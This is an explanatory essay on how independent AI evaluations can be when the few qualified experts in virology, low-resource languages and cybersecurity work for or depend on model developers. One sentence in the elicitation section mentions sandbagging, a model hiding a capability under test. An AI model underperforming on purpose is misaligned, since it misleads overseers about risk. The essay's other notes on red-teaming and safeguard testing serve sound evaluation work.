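# Evaluator independence when the only domain experts also build the models

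## What evaluator independence means when experts are few

Evaluators of AI systems are independent when they can choose their tests, reach conclusions and publish them without gaining or losing from the developer's approval. An evaluator is any person or organisation that designs, runs, grades or interprets a test of a model, and the developer is the company or institute that builds the model. For some tests, only a few specialists know enough to write the questions, and many of them work for developers, take fees from them or hope to join them.

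Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a user with dangerous laboratory work on viruses. One existing test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and experts who answered the same text-only part got 21.1% right. The developer now wants a new test of this difficulty, but everyone it can find with the expertise to write one is an employee, a contractor or someone who has applied for a job there, and so has a reason to keep the developer happy.

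In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff test the model. In contracted evaluation, the developer hires an outsider to do it, and in third-party evaluation, the developer neither hires nor directs the outsider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists three advantages of third-party evaluation: scale, because thousands of people are willing to probe a model; diversity of backgrounds; and freedom from commercial and contractual ties. Scale helps little in the virology case, because few of the people willing to probe a model can write the questions. The third-party label also doesn't guarantee freedom from ties, since it would cover a university virologist with an application pending at the developer.

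First-party evaluation has advantages. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), noted that developers have ready access to the relevant material and that their internal testing was then more mature than external testing. NTIA still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because people may be more forgiving when they evaluate their own work. Governments cannot easily fill the gap either. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), regulators can require an evaluation but rarely have the subject knowledge to design its criteria.

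### Where a conflict can enter a test

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement. How much harm it can do depends on which step of the evaluation the conflicted person works on. The steps are choosing the threat or skill to test, writing the test items, drawing out the model's best performance, grading the answers, setting the score that counts as worrying, interpreting the result and publishing it. The developer benefits from a low score when the test measures a dangerous skill and from a high score when it measures a useful one.

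Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developing an evaluation starts with a theory of how harm could happen, which somebody must turn into questions that a test can answer. A virologist who would rather not embarrass the developer can choose to test a skill that the model is known to lack, even though an attacker could manage without it. Once the developer publishes a report, any reader can see which skill was tested, but only someone who knows laboratory work can see that a different skill would have been more telling.

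Items are harder to inspect, partly for good reasons. Models that have trained on a test's questions score too high on it, so *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping questions or answers private. (The Network links government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and the European Union.) But privacy also makes it harder to notice if an author with a conflict of interest has written items so obscure or badly worded that any model would fail them. A low expert score, such as the 21.1% above, doesn't show whether this has happened, because hard questions and bad questions both produce low scores. Only another virologist who has read the items can tell which kind they are.

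The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and tuning to draw out the best performance a model can give. An evaluator who tries one prompt and counts each refusal as an inability will report a low score, though an accurate one for that prompt. The Network warns that weak elicitation can badly underestimate a model, and asks evaluators who refine their methods to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. Without that record, a reader has almost no chance of noticing weak elicitation. An outsider with equal access to the model can at least try stronger elicitation and compare the results. Whoever controls the model can also make it hide a capability, a behaviour called sandbagging. Thurnherr and colleagues mention in a note that researchers have shown people can do this through prompting or training.

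Grading is easier to check, provided the evaluator keeps the model's answers. Useful answers fail if the rubric requires every minor detail of a protocol. Software now often does the grading, and the Network wants evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. An outsider who has the answers and the rubric can regrade the answers, though regrading virology answers still requires a virologist.

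The threshold is the easiest step to trace, because if the developer publishes it before the test, anyone can see whether it changes afterwards. Judging whether it was set in the right place to begin with again takes specialists. Interpreting the score takes specialist knowledge only in part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists common errors in safety reasoning: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring contrary results, and overestimating how far an attacker's limits protect the public. A careful reader with no knowledge of biology can catch the first and perhaps the second. Thurnherr and colleagues add that a sound interpretation can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. Whoever writes a test therefore tends to interpret its results too, and the same conflict of interest affects both steps.

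Publication is the last stage, and unpublished results are the hardest problem for an outsider to detect. The Beam report discloses that it left out the 172 questions with images, so readers can discount its result accordingly, which they can't do for a test that nobody publishes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers largely control what is evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays, what is released and how the results are interpreted. Bommasani and colleagues call for public disclosure of whether the developer pays an outside evaluator and whether it limits what the evaluator may disclose. They cite the research group Epoch's testing of OpenAI's o3 model on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark as a sign that such norms need strengthening.

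### Finding a fault and reporting it

Accounting scholars have worked on a similar problem for decades, because companies hire and pay the auditors who check their books. The definition that helps most here is that of DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. As Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote it, audit quality is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. A joint probability is the product of two simpler ones:

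quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports the fault, once found)

"Market assessed" means that DeAngelo was describing what outsiders believe about an auditor. For AI tests, the actual probabilities matter more, and a "fault" can be a dangerous ability in the model or a defect in the test that hides one. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call DeAngelo's definition one of the two most cited. The other, by DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher quality with greater assurance of good financial reporting, which describes the outcome without dividing it into parts. DeAngelo's definition is useful when experts are few because it has two parts. The literature review *External Audit Quality* links these to an auditor's competence and independence, and a small field may have nobody who is strong in both.

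The figures in this table are invented. The insider is a virologist paid by the developer, and the outsider is a capable tester who has no ties to the developer and knows little virology.

| Evaluator | Finds the fault | Reports it, once found | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Outsider | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Insider with protected reporting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

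Replacing the insider with the outsider makes the test worse, even though the outsider is almost twice as likely to report a fault once it is found. The outsider would be the better choice if they found more than 42% of the faults, or if the insider reported fewer than about 42% of the faults they found. Protecting the insider's reports, for instance with a contract that lets the virologist publish without the developer's consent, works better than using the outsider or an unprotected insider. Real values for these rates are hard to get because a fault that someone finds but doesn't report leaves no record.

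The product also shows which improvement would raise quality more for each evaluator. For the insider, ten more percentage points of reporting add 0.08 to quality, and ten more of finding add 0.05. For the outsider, ten more points of finding add 0.095, while perfect reporting would add less than 0.02. Having someone other than the developer pay the evaluator improves reporting, as does a cooling-off period (a required wait before moving between evaluating a company and working for it). Repeating the test with a different group mainly improves finding. So does embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer, though *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for them to keep full editorial control. Excluding conflicted experts is the awkward remedy because, in a small field, it both raises reporting and lowers finding.

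Using both people is often better than choosing one. If the insider and the outsider in the table work separately, and what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds or reports, the chance that at least one of them reports a given fault is 1 − (0.60 × 0.67), or about 0.60. Even if the outsider finds nothing that the insider would have missed, the chance falls only to about 0.57, because the outsider still reports some of what the insider finds but doesn't report.

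The formula fits AI tests less well than company accounts in two ways. First, the accounts exist before the auditor arrives, whereas an AI evaluator often designs the test as well as interpreting the results. An evaluator who would prefer not to find a fault can write a test that will miss it, so a conflict of interest can lower the probability of finding a fault as well as the probability of reporting it. Second, the formula ignores false alarms, so an evaluator who reported every model as dangerous would score perfectly despite being useless.

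### Why general evaluation skill is not enough

A skilled generalist tester can find many faults without knowing any virology. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's test often find errors in the code, results that change with small changes in the prompt, and hidden bias in the scoring. The 0.35 in the table is best read as an average over faults like these, which a generalist will usually catch, and faults in the subject matter, which a generalist will almost always miss.

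The substantive faults mostly concern construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The Forum gives two examples. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon or only a good general education in microbiology. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice computer system, may measure real offensive skill or a talent for puzzles. Statistical checks on the scores can't separate these explanations; that takes someone who has done the work and remembers where it gets difficult. Specialists also know ways around a safeguard that a generalist would not think to try, such as asking about a chemical in an unusual notation.

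The official guidance has a gap in the same place. The Network's document explains how to select, run and debug an existing automated test, but not how to build a new one or interpret results. It also excludes expert capability assessment because it requires domain-specific expertise. That is a sensible limit for a manual for new evaluators, but it makes the manual least useful at the steps where a developer is most likely to depend on its own experts.

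Conversely, knowing virology does not make someone good at elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts with both skills are scarce and that the field needs dedicated training to produce more of them. Thurnherr and colleagues agree that few people are currently proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations, but they expect that public and private bodies with enough money can build expertise in a particular field over time. If they are right, the shortage is partly due to a lack of funding, though more funding would be of little help to a developer that needs its test this month.

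### Four kinds of dependence

The most familiar kind of dependence is financial. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that outside evaluators who need a steady flow of work from developers have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Simunic and Stein describe DeAngelo's account of the same problem in auditing. Firms bid below cost in the first year to win a new client, and expect to recover the loss later, once they know the client's books and can work more cheaply. The client can then threaten to leave, which would deprive the auditor of the later profit. DeAngelo thought the auditor's other clients would discourage it from giving in, since they might also leave if they learned that it had changed its findings to suit one of them, and concluded that large firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein were doubtful, partly because nobody had shown that auditors' costs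 fall in this way.

For AI evaluators, the counterweight of having other clients looks weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, whose goodwill evaluators depend on for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator with three clients would lose a lot if any of them left, and it has few other clients to keep it honest.

Evaluators can depend on developers for their careers without being paid by them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say that it overlaps heavily with developers' staff and with the evaluators developers hire. An evaluator who criticises a developer may therefore be criticising a future employer. Career dependence also affects people who already work for developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or to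 approve a model early to meet its release date. Disclosure forms are more likely to miss career dependence than any other kind, since a virologist may be thinking about a job with a developer without having applied for one.

A developer can also use access to its model to put pressure on evaluators who want neither its money nor its jobs. Bommasani and colleagues describe terms of service that often forbid safety research, so that a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to the other resources a test needs, including computing power, data and funding. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and finds that evaluators who designed their own tests, but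 did not control these resources, never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and based on published documents, so the study shows a pattern but cannot establish how common it is. Access affects both factors in DeAngelo's product, because too little of it makes faults harder to find and fear of losing it makes them harder to report. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, AEF-1, accordingly sets minimum conditions for access as well as for the evaluator's autonomy.

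An evaluator free of the other three kinds of dependence may still share the developer's outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite an observation by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that many evaluators and developers' employees have the same friends and professional networks and think alike about the risks of AI. They warn of a "monoculture". A retired virologist with a secure pension and no career ambitions may have trained beside the developer's team and may agree with them about which threats are plausible. Such a person will report every fault they find but miss those the team missed. Citing research on expert judgement, Kalkar and colleagues add that biases affect what experts notice even when this is unintended. They don't measure how much this distorts AI tests, and doing so would be hard because, when a whole field shares an outlook, there is nobody to compare it with.

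### Who should write the test

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for writing a test. A government institute can write it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the developer at a distance but is expensive. The institute can also write it jointly with experts under contract. Governments, foundations or developers can fund outsiders to write it independently, which encourages new ideas but gives the government less control over quality. Finally, the developer can write it cheaply and with a great deal of expertise, but has a conflict of interest.

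To choose among these, they first ask who is capable of writing the test and then who is suitable, judging suitability partly by speed and independence. This order is reasonable because an independent evaluator who cannot write the test is no use. In a small field, though, everyone capable may have ties to the developer, which leaves no independent evaluator to choose. The memo's fallback is verification. If the test writer's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body could tell that the test does not work and how long that would take. For virology, the answer depends on whether the public body has its own virologist.

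One of the memo's worked examples, close to the case at the start of this section, is an uplift study on biological weapons that uses only unclassified information. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. Thurnherr and colleagues judge that this one needs subject knowledge much more than technical skill or deep access to the model. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups to develop such studies, and perhaps also require developers to produce some that others can verify. If a test needs classified information and extensive access to the model, they would have a government institute write it in-house. The memo's list of contributors gives an idea of how small the field is. It includes people from the UK's AI Safety Institute and from Apollo Research and SecureBio, which both test models, as well as a research engineer who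 had worked on evaluations at OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum speaks for developers, and says that its report mainly describes what its member firms do or have considered doing. It gives three reasons for a developer to bring in outsiders. The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests and whether the conclusions follow from them. The second is robustness, in which outsiders use methods of their own choosing to see whether the conclusions still hold. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says they most often provide specialist knowledge in areas such as biosecurity.

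The Forum calls all of this third-party assessment. By the definitions given earlier, much of it is contracted evaluation, and a virologist who supplements the developer's team is for practical purposes part of a first-party test. That work can be very valuable, since it raises the chance of finding a fault. It doesn't make the public more likely to hear of one, because the Forum describes the resulting tests as for the developer's internal use. It also leaves fewer experts to confirm the test afterwards, because a virologist who helped write it is badly placed to do so, and in a field this small there may be no other virologist to ask.

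## Low-resource languages: the same teams build the models and the tests

As in virology, a developer may struggle to find an outside expert in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few specialists in language technology. These languages offer better evidence than virology about the effects of this shortage, because the teams usually publish their models, tests and scores. For several of these languages, one institution produces all three.

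### Why so few people can write the tests

Basque is a moderate case of a low-resource language. In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) rank it 52nd among the languages of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 0.035% of the content against 46% for English. Somali's share is about an eighth of Basque's. The *Latxa* team combined seven collections of Basque text, removed duplicates and poor material, and had 1.22 billion words left.

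A language can have many speakers but few people who can write tests for it, because test writers need to know the language as its speakers do and understand how models fail. Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people and more than 1,000 languages, and *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) noted that the major models did not support most of those languages. Even people who only grade answers are scarce. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes annotators proficient in several languages as hard to find and expensive. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) screened 370,000 papers, found 2,024 with multilingual tests, and concluded that these tests concentrate on languages with plenty of text.

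The money for tests often comes from projects to build models. Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, through its funding programme for national language models. The Basque and Spanish governments and the European Union supported the Basque models and tests together. A linguist who wants paid work writing tests may therefore have to join a team that builds models.

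### Models and tests from one institution

HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, released its Latxa models and four multiple-choice tests in a single paper with nine authors. The team collected the questions from official language exams of 1998 to 2008, practice tests for public-service jobs, and online trivia games instead of writing their own. Software compared the model's choice with the answer key, so nobody had to judge the answers. All the questions are public. The largest Latxa model scored far above every other open model in the comparison, but it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on only one of the four tests, the language exam.

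AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the SEA-LION models and also leads the SEA-HELM test suite, which first covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Susanto and colleagues took some items from existing datasets, while linguists and paid native speakers, mostly local students and members of the public, wrote or translated others. Software scored most tasks, and GPT-4 graded the chat task. The team published sample items with their answers in the paper and planned to release its own datasets under an open licence. It also thanked the SEA-LION team for feedback. SEA-LION models came first in both size classes, scoring 63.2 out of 100 among the small models and 67.1 among the large ones. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 came second in both, with 60.0 and 65.4. GPT-4o, included for reference, scored 68.9.

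AI Singapore still tests its models this way. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports a score of 63.44 for the larger new model on an updated SEA-HELM, against 49.30 for the Nvidia model AI Singapore built it from. The report compares the new models only with Nvidia's Nemotron family, so these figures measure the benefit of the extra training but give little indication of how SEA-LION ranks against other developers' models.

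The overlap is looser at Cohere, the Canadian developer of the multilingual Aya models. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) revised a widely used general-knowledge test for many languages. Thirteen of its 24 authors worked for Cohere, Cohere's research arm, AI Singapore or Meta, all of which build language models. Singh also co-wrote the paper on Cohere's Aya Expanse. AI Singapore has since added a shorter version of Global MMLU to SEA-HELM, so it now tests its own models on a benchmark that some of its staff helped write. In India, Doddapaneni and colleagues published text collections, a benchmark and models in one paper in 2023, and some of SEA-HELM's Tamil questions come from that paper.

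### How a home-built test can favour its maker

One item from KALAHI, a set of 150 Filipino questions in SEA-HELM, shows why outsiders have trouble checking such tests. A shopper asks a sales assistant for a shirt in size XL, and the assistant doesn't speak:

| Filipino | tinaas-baba | lang | niya | ang kanyang mga kilay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | raised and lowered | just | she | her eyebrows |

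In one question, the model must explain what a woman meant. According to the answer key, she meant that the shop has the size. The wrong answers include that the shop doesn't have it and that she isn't sure. An evaluator who has never lived among Filipinos can't tell whether the key is right, or whether a speaker from another region would accept it, so AI Singapore wrote the questions with native speakers from the Philippines. In the 2026 version, the model no longer sees any options, and an AI grader marks its free-form answer against criteria for that question.

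Such a test can favor its maker without any cheating, because a team that knows a few good sources of text will tend to use them for both training and testing. Etxaniz and colleagues searched for runs of words that appeared in both Latxa's training text and the tests, and found no evidence that whole questions had leaked. That search would miss a newspaper article that covers the same fact in other words. Latxa's training text includes some 176,000 articles from a Basque daily, and many of the trivia questions concern the Basque Country. Local knowledge is a real skill, so part of any advantage here is deserved, but an advantage over a rival that learned equally well from different local sources is doubtful.

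Translating both the training data and the test creates a similar match between them. *XNLIeu* (2024) tested whether models could tell if one Basque sentence followed from another. Models trained on translated examples did best, but their lead was smaller on items originally written in Basque than on translated ones. A team that translates both its training data and its test will therefore tend to overestimate how well its model handles natural Basque. The experiment measured the effect of the match, regardless of who made the data. The paper also found that machine translation often changed the meaning of items, which professional translators then corrected.

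Some languages also require test builders to choose a dialect or way of writing. Cantonese has no standard written form, and its speakers use either traditional or simplified characters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canada's AI safety institute chose Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters for its test prompts. That was a sensible choice, but if a developer made the same choice for both training and testing, its model would look better than a rival's model that had learned Cantonese from mainland text.

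The choice of languages can matter more than any single test item. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B officially supports only two of SEA-HELM's original five languages, Indonesian and Vietnamese. It ranked last of nine small models on the five-language average, but would have ranked fifth on those two languages alone. SEA-LION supports all five and ranks first on both averages.

Answer format can have a similar effect. SEA-HELM requires answers to begin with a set word, such as *Jawaban* ("answer") in Indonesian, and treats a response without it as blank. Any developer can train a model to follow such instructions, but the developer that wrote them will find it easiest.

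The same people may also write both the training examples and the test items, and a model can learn their phrasing along with the language. Susanto and colleagues omit details about their annotators from the paper to protect the annotators' anonymity, but offer those details on request, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether this happened.

Finally, GPT-4 might rate a model too highly in the chat task if the developer trained it on GPT-4's answers, because a grader may give higher scores to a style like its own. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that GPT-4's grades departed from human judgement in low-resource languages and in languages with non-Latin scripts. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), small open models trained as graders for Spanish and Basque sometimes matched or beat proprietary ones. Testers could use such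 a grader instead, and it need not come from any developer whose model is under test.

### Do the scores show a home advantage?

No published study seems to have measured whether home-built tests favour home-built models in these languages. The measurement would be simple in principle. It would take the home model's lead over a rival on the home tests and subtract its lead over the same rival on other people's tests:

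home advantage = lead on home tests − lead on outside tests

The Latxa paper gives enough scores for a rough attempt. The first four tests in this table are HiTZ's new ones, and the last two are older.

| Test | Latxa 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | Latxa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | 60.65 | 56.70 | +3.95 |
| EusReading | 50.57 | 75.85 | −25.28 |
| EusTrivia | 62.45 | 73.12 | −10.67 |
| EusExams | 51.90 | 70.22 | −18.32 |
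| Belebele | 71.67 | 90.67 | −19.00 |
| BasqueGLUE | 59.74 | 66.54 | −6.80 |

Latxa trails by an average of 12.6 points on the new tests and 12.9 on the older ones, so the home advantage is only about 0.3 points. But the six tests measure different skills, and that is too few to average out the differences. The older tests are not fully independent either, because Latxa co-author Mikel Artetxe also co-wrote one of them, Belebele, a reading test that covers 122 language variants.

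A year later HiTZ had a stronger model and a better way to check it. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited Basque speakers to a website where they could put any question to two models and choose the better answer. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences. HiTZ's Basque tests ranked the models much as the speakers did, with a rank correlation above 0.80, and the agreement was strongest for tests originally written in Basque. The speakers rated the quality of Latxa's Basque on par with that of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ranked Latxa behind GPT-4o overall.

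This is fairly good evidence that HiTZ's tests measure something Basque speakers care about. It is weaker evidence against a home advantage, since most of the models in the comparison were HiTZ's own variants and we can learn little about outside rivals from a correlation among these. HiTZ also ran the website and offered prizes, which attracted dishonest voters it had to ban. Latxa was further behind Claude on tests by HiTZ researchers, trailing by an average of 8.7 points, than on three multilingual tests, where it trailed by 6.4. But HiTZ's first four tests had been public for months before that version of Claude came out, so Claude may have trained on them. A held-out test set, which the developer has never seen, would remove that doubt.

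Teams that test their own models also publish results that they presumably hoped would be better. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared image-reading models built on Latxa with others built on the mostly English Llama, and found no clear advantage for Latxa after four native speakers had rated 199 samples. In AI Singapore's own test, its smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model scored well below one of Nvidia's models on Thai and Vietnamese culture. Results like these make deliberate rigging unlikely, but they can't rule out a small bias, which would matter most in comparisons between rival regional models with similar scores. HiTZ could not make such a comparison with its nearest Basque rival, Llama-eus, because that model was not yet public.

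### Tests by people outside the developer

HiTZ's website let outsiders choose the questions and the winners, but the developer still ran the site. *EstLLM* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Estonian, with the models' names hidden while users voted. The Estonian team's 8-billion-parameter model shared first rank among the open models with several much larger ones. Hiding the names protects against voters favoring the home team, but the developer can still influence the result by choosing which rivals to include or whom to invite.

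A research community called Masakhane, rather than a model developer, has led the design of tests for African languages. It produced Uhura, a set of benchmarks translated from English, and AfroBench, which covers 64 languages. Adan and colleagues report that the Uhura team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and that several of its authors worked for a model provider. AfroBench depended on credits from two providers, and IrokoBench, another African benchmark, on five short-term sources of support. Community authorship only partly separates the people who write the items from those who build the models, and it doesn't help much with access to the models. Reliance on English originals also leaves it unclear whether a low score reflects a weak model or a question that doesn't suit the place.

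Government institutes had more resources. Vij and colleagues describe a joint multilingual testing exercise involving Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts to test whether the models' safeguards held against requests involving crime, privacy violations or intellectual property, and against attempts to bypass them. Singapore's institute ran the models, an AI grader from a different model family marked the answers, and people at the institutes then marked them again.

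The AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in each of the other four languages. Scarce text can't fully explain the disagreement, since Japanese and French have plenty of it. The graders disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the AI grader often passed.

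These rates are less impressive than they look. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, so a grader that approved everything would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time. The Japanese rate is not far below that. Most languages also had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, and the main results come from a single run per language.

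The exercise also showed how easily a translated prompt can fail. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless. Vij and colleagues concluded that prompts should ideally be rewritten for each language, though they admit this would make the results harder to compare.

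A later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that this exercise used two AI graders instead of the previous round's one, and that the human annotators wrote fuller notes. According to Adan and colleagues, automatic grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages.

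### Who can run a test

Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten institutes in the international network did in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, annotated and analysed Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. For the agents exercise it also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published reports don't show it running a model in either exercise.

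Wealth alone doesn't explain this division. Like Kenya, Canada has no documented model runs, though it translated prompts and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises. The published reports don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or had no alternative. Either way, an institute that supplies the language expertise but doesn't run the model can't easily try a different prompt or repeat a test when the result looks wrong.

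Among the twelve African projects in the same study, the two rated most independent were also cheap. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of GPU time for a speech recognition study. A South African team built SAfriSenti, a text sentiment project, with university hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so these projects' high ratings partly follow from the definition. The costs still suggest that a small team can afford a useful language test. None of the twelve had a permanent staff with its own computers and several years of funding, which a team would need to test each new model as it came out.

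## Biosecurity and cyber: where the experts work and why secrecy shrinks the pool

Builders of language tests can publish the questions, and any fluent speaker can then look for mistakes. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network needs a rarer kind of expert, and its builders often have good reasons to keep it private. Developers have coped partly by sharing. Anthropic and Reflection, which makes the Beam model, use the same virology test, and at least five developers have used the same company for cyber tests.

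### Biologists who can test a model

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by a co-developer of the Virology Capabilities Test, puts the number of virologists from top programmes at a few hundred. Practical experience is harder to get than a degree. To work with pathogens such as SARS or H5N1 influenza, researchers need a series of approvals, including a certified facility, security clearances, special training and continuing medical checks.

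Gryphon Scientific, a US biosecurity consultancy, began working with AI developers in February 2023 after Anthropic approached it. Casagrande (2023) described the work to US senators in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. Gryphon's testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Specialists are few, and even one round gives them several hundred answers to judge, so their time is scarce too. Anthropic also noted in 2023 that red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) takes a lot of time and subject expertise in fields like biosecurity.

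Besides testing models, Gryphon helped developers write biosecurity policies and held workshops with more than 20 experts to identify the kinds of misuse that Anthropic should train its models not to assist. A firm that has helped design safeguards has a reason to judge them favorably when it later tests them. Still, despite the fees, Casagrande told the senators of being "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models already were, though the statement contained only a summary of what Gryphon could share publicly.

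In April 2024 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join it. Two years later, Deloitte helped build virology tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the contractor Signature Science and the nonprofit SecureBio, according to *SecureBio*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic may therefore have drawn on some of the same specialists as in 2023, under a different company name.

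SecureBio also co-developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Bryce Cai, who works on SecureBio's AI team, calls the organisation one of the few measuring what AI models can do in biosecurity. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes several of its tests. Universities have experts too, but they had few public tests to work with. In its 2024 *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found very few published risk tests for biological AI models, which work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The Center wanted the government or a third party to supply standard tests so that developers would not each have to invent their own.

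### Security firms and developers' own testers

Cybersecurity has a far larger workforce, and some of its tests are public. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, and added other benchmarks as they came out. It has its own specialists in its Frontier Red Team but still uses outside partners. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that these partners offer an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than the company could build alone.

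One of the partners is Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That much money should help it survive losing a client. But its investors presumably expect it to grow, and only a few companies buy tests of unreleased frontier models.

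Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm, attacks leading models before release to find their weak points. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists four evaluations by Gray Swan and one by Irregular under the heading of third-party assurance. If Reflection hired the two firms, these were contracted evaluations, however skilled the testers were.

### How secrecy narrows the choice

Secrecy adds further requirements to a list that few people could meet in the first place. Suppose that 300 virologists could judge a certain classified test, that one in ten has the clearance to see it, and that half have no tie to a developer. If clearances and ties were unrelated, 15 people would qualify:

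300 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 15

These figures are invented, and the true answer could well be lower, because people with clearances are probably more likely to have ties to developers. People often get clearances through government contracts, and the contractors may also work for developers. Gryphon Scientific's *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*, prepared for a US intelligence research agency, advertised the firm's experience of dealing with AI threats for government bodies and companies that develop language models.

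Information can be hazardous even when it isn't classified. A good question about how a dangerous experiment goes wrong, published with its answer, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Test writers can leave out the worst material, as the Virology Capabilities Test does, but then they measure a related skill and must argue that it is evidence of the dangerous one. Or they can keep the material in and show the test to very few people, which leaves almost nobody to spot a bad question.

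The Johns Hopkins Center suggested getting around this for biological models by reusing tests that scientists already have for ordinary research. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had done so. They compared two versions of the model, one trained without sequences resembling worrying viral proteins, and measured how well each predicted the effects of mutations. Removing the sequences made the predictions worse for viral proteins without unduly harming those for other proteins. The comparison used existing laboratory data from a benchmark called ProteinGym, so another group with access to both versions could repeat it without writing any hazardous questions. However, the developers still chose and ran the test. The Center also conceded that developers have no ready-made tests for purely hostile skills, such as getting past companies' checks on DNA orders.

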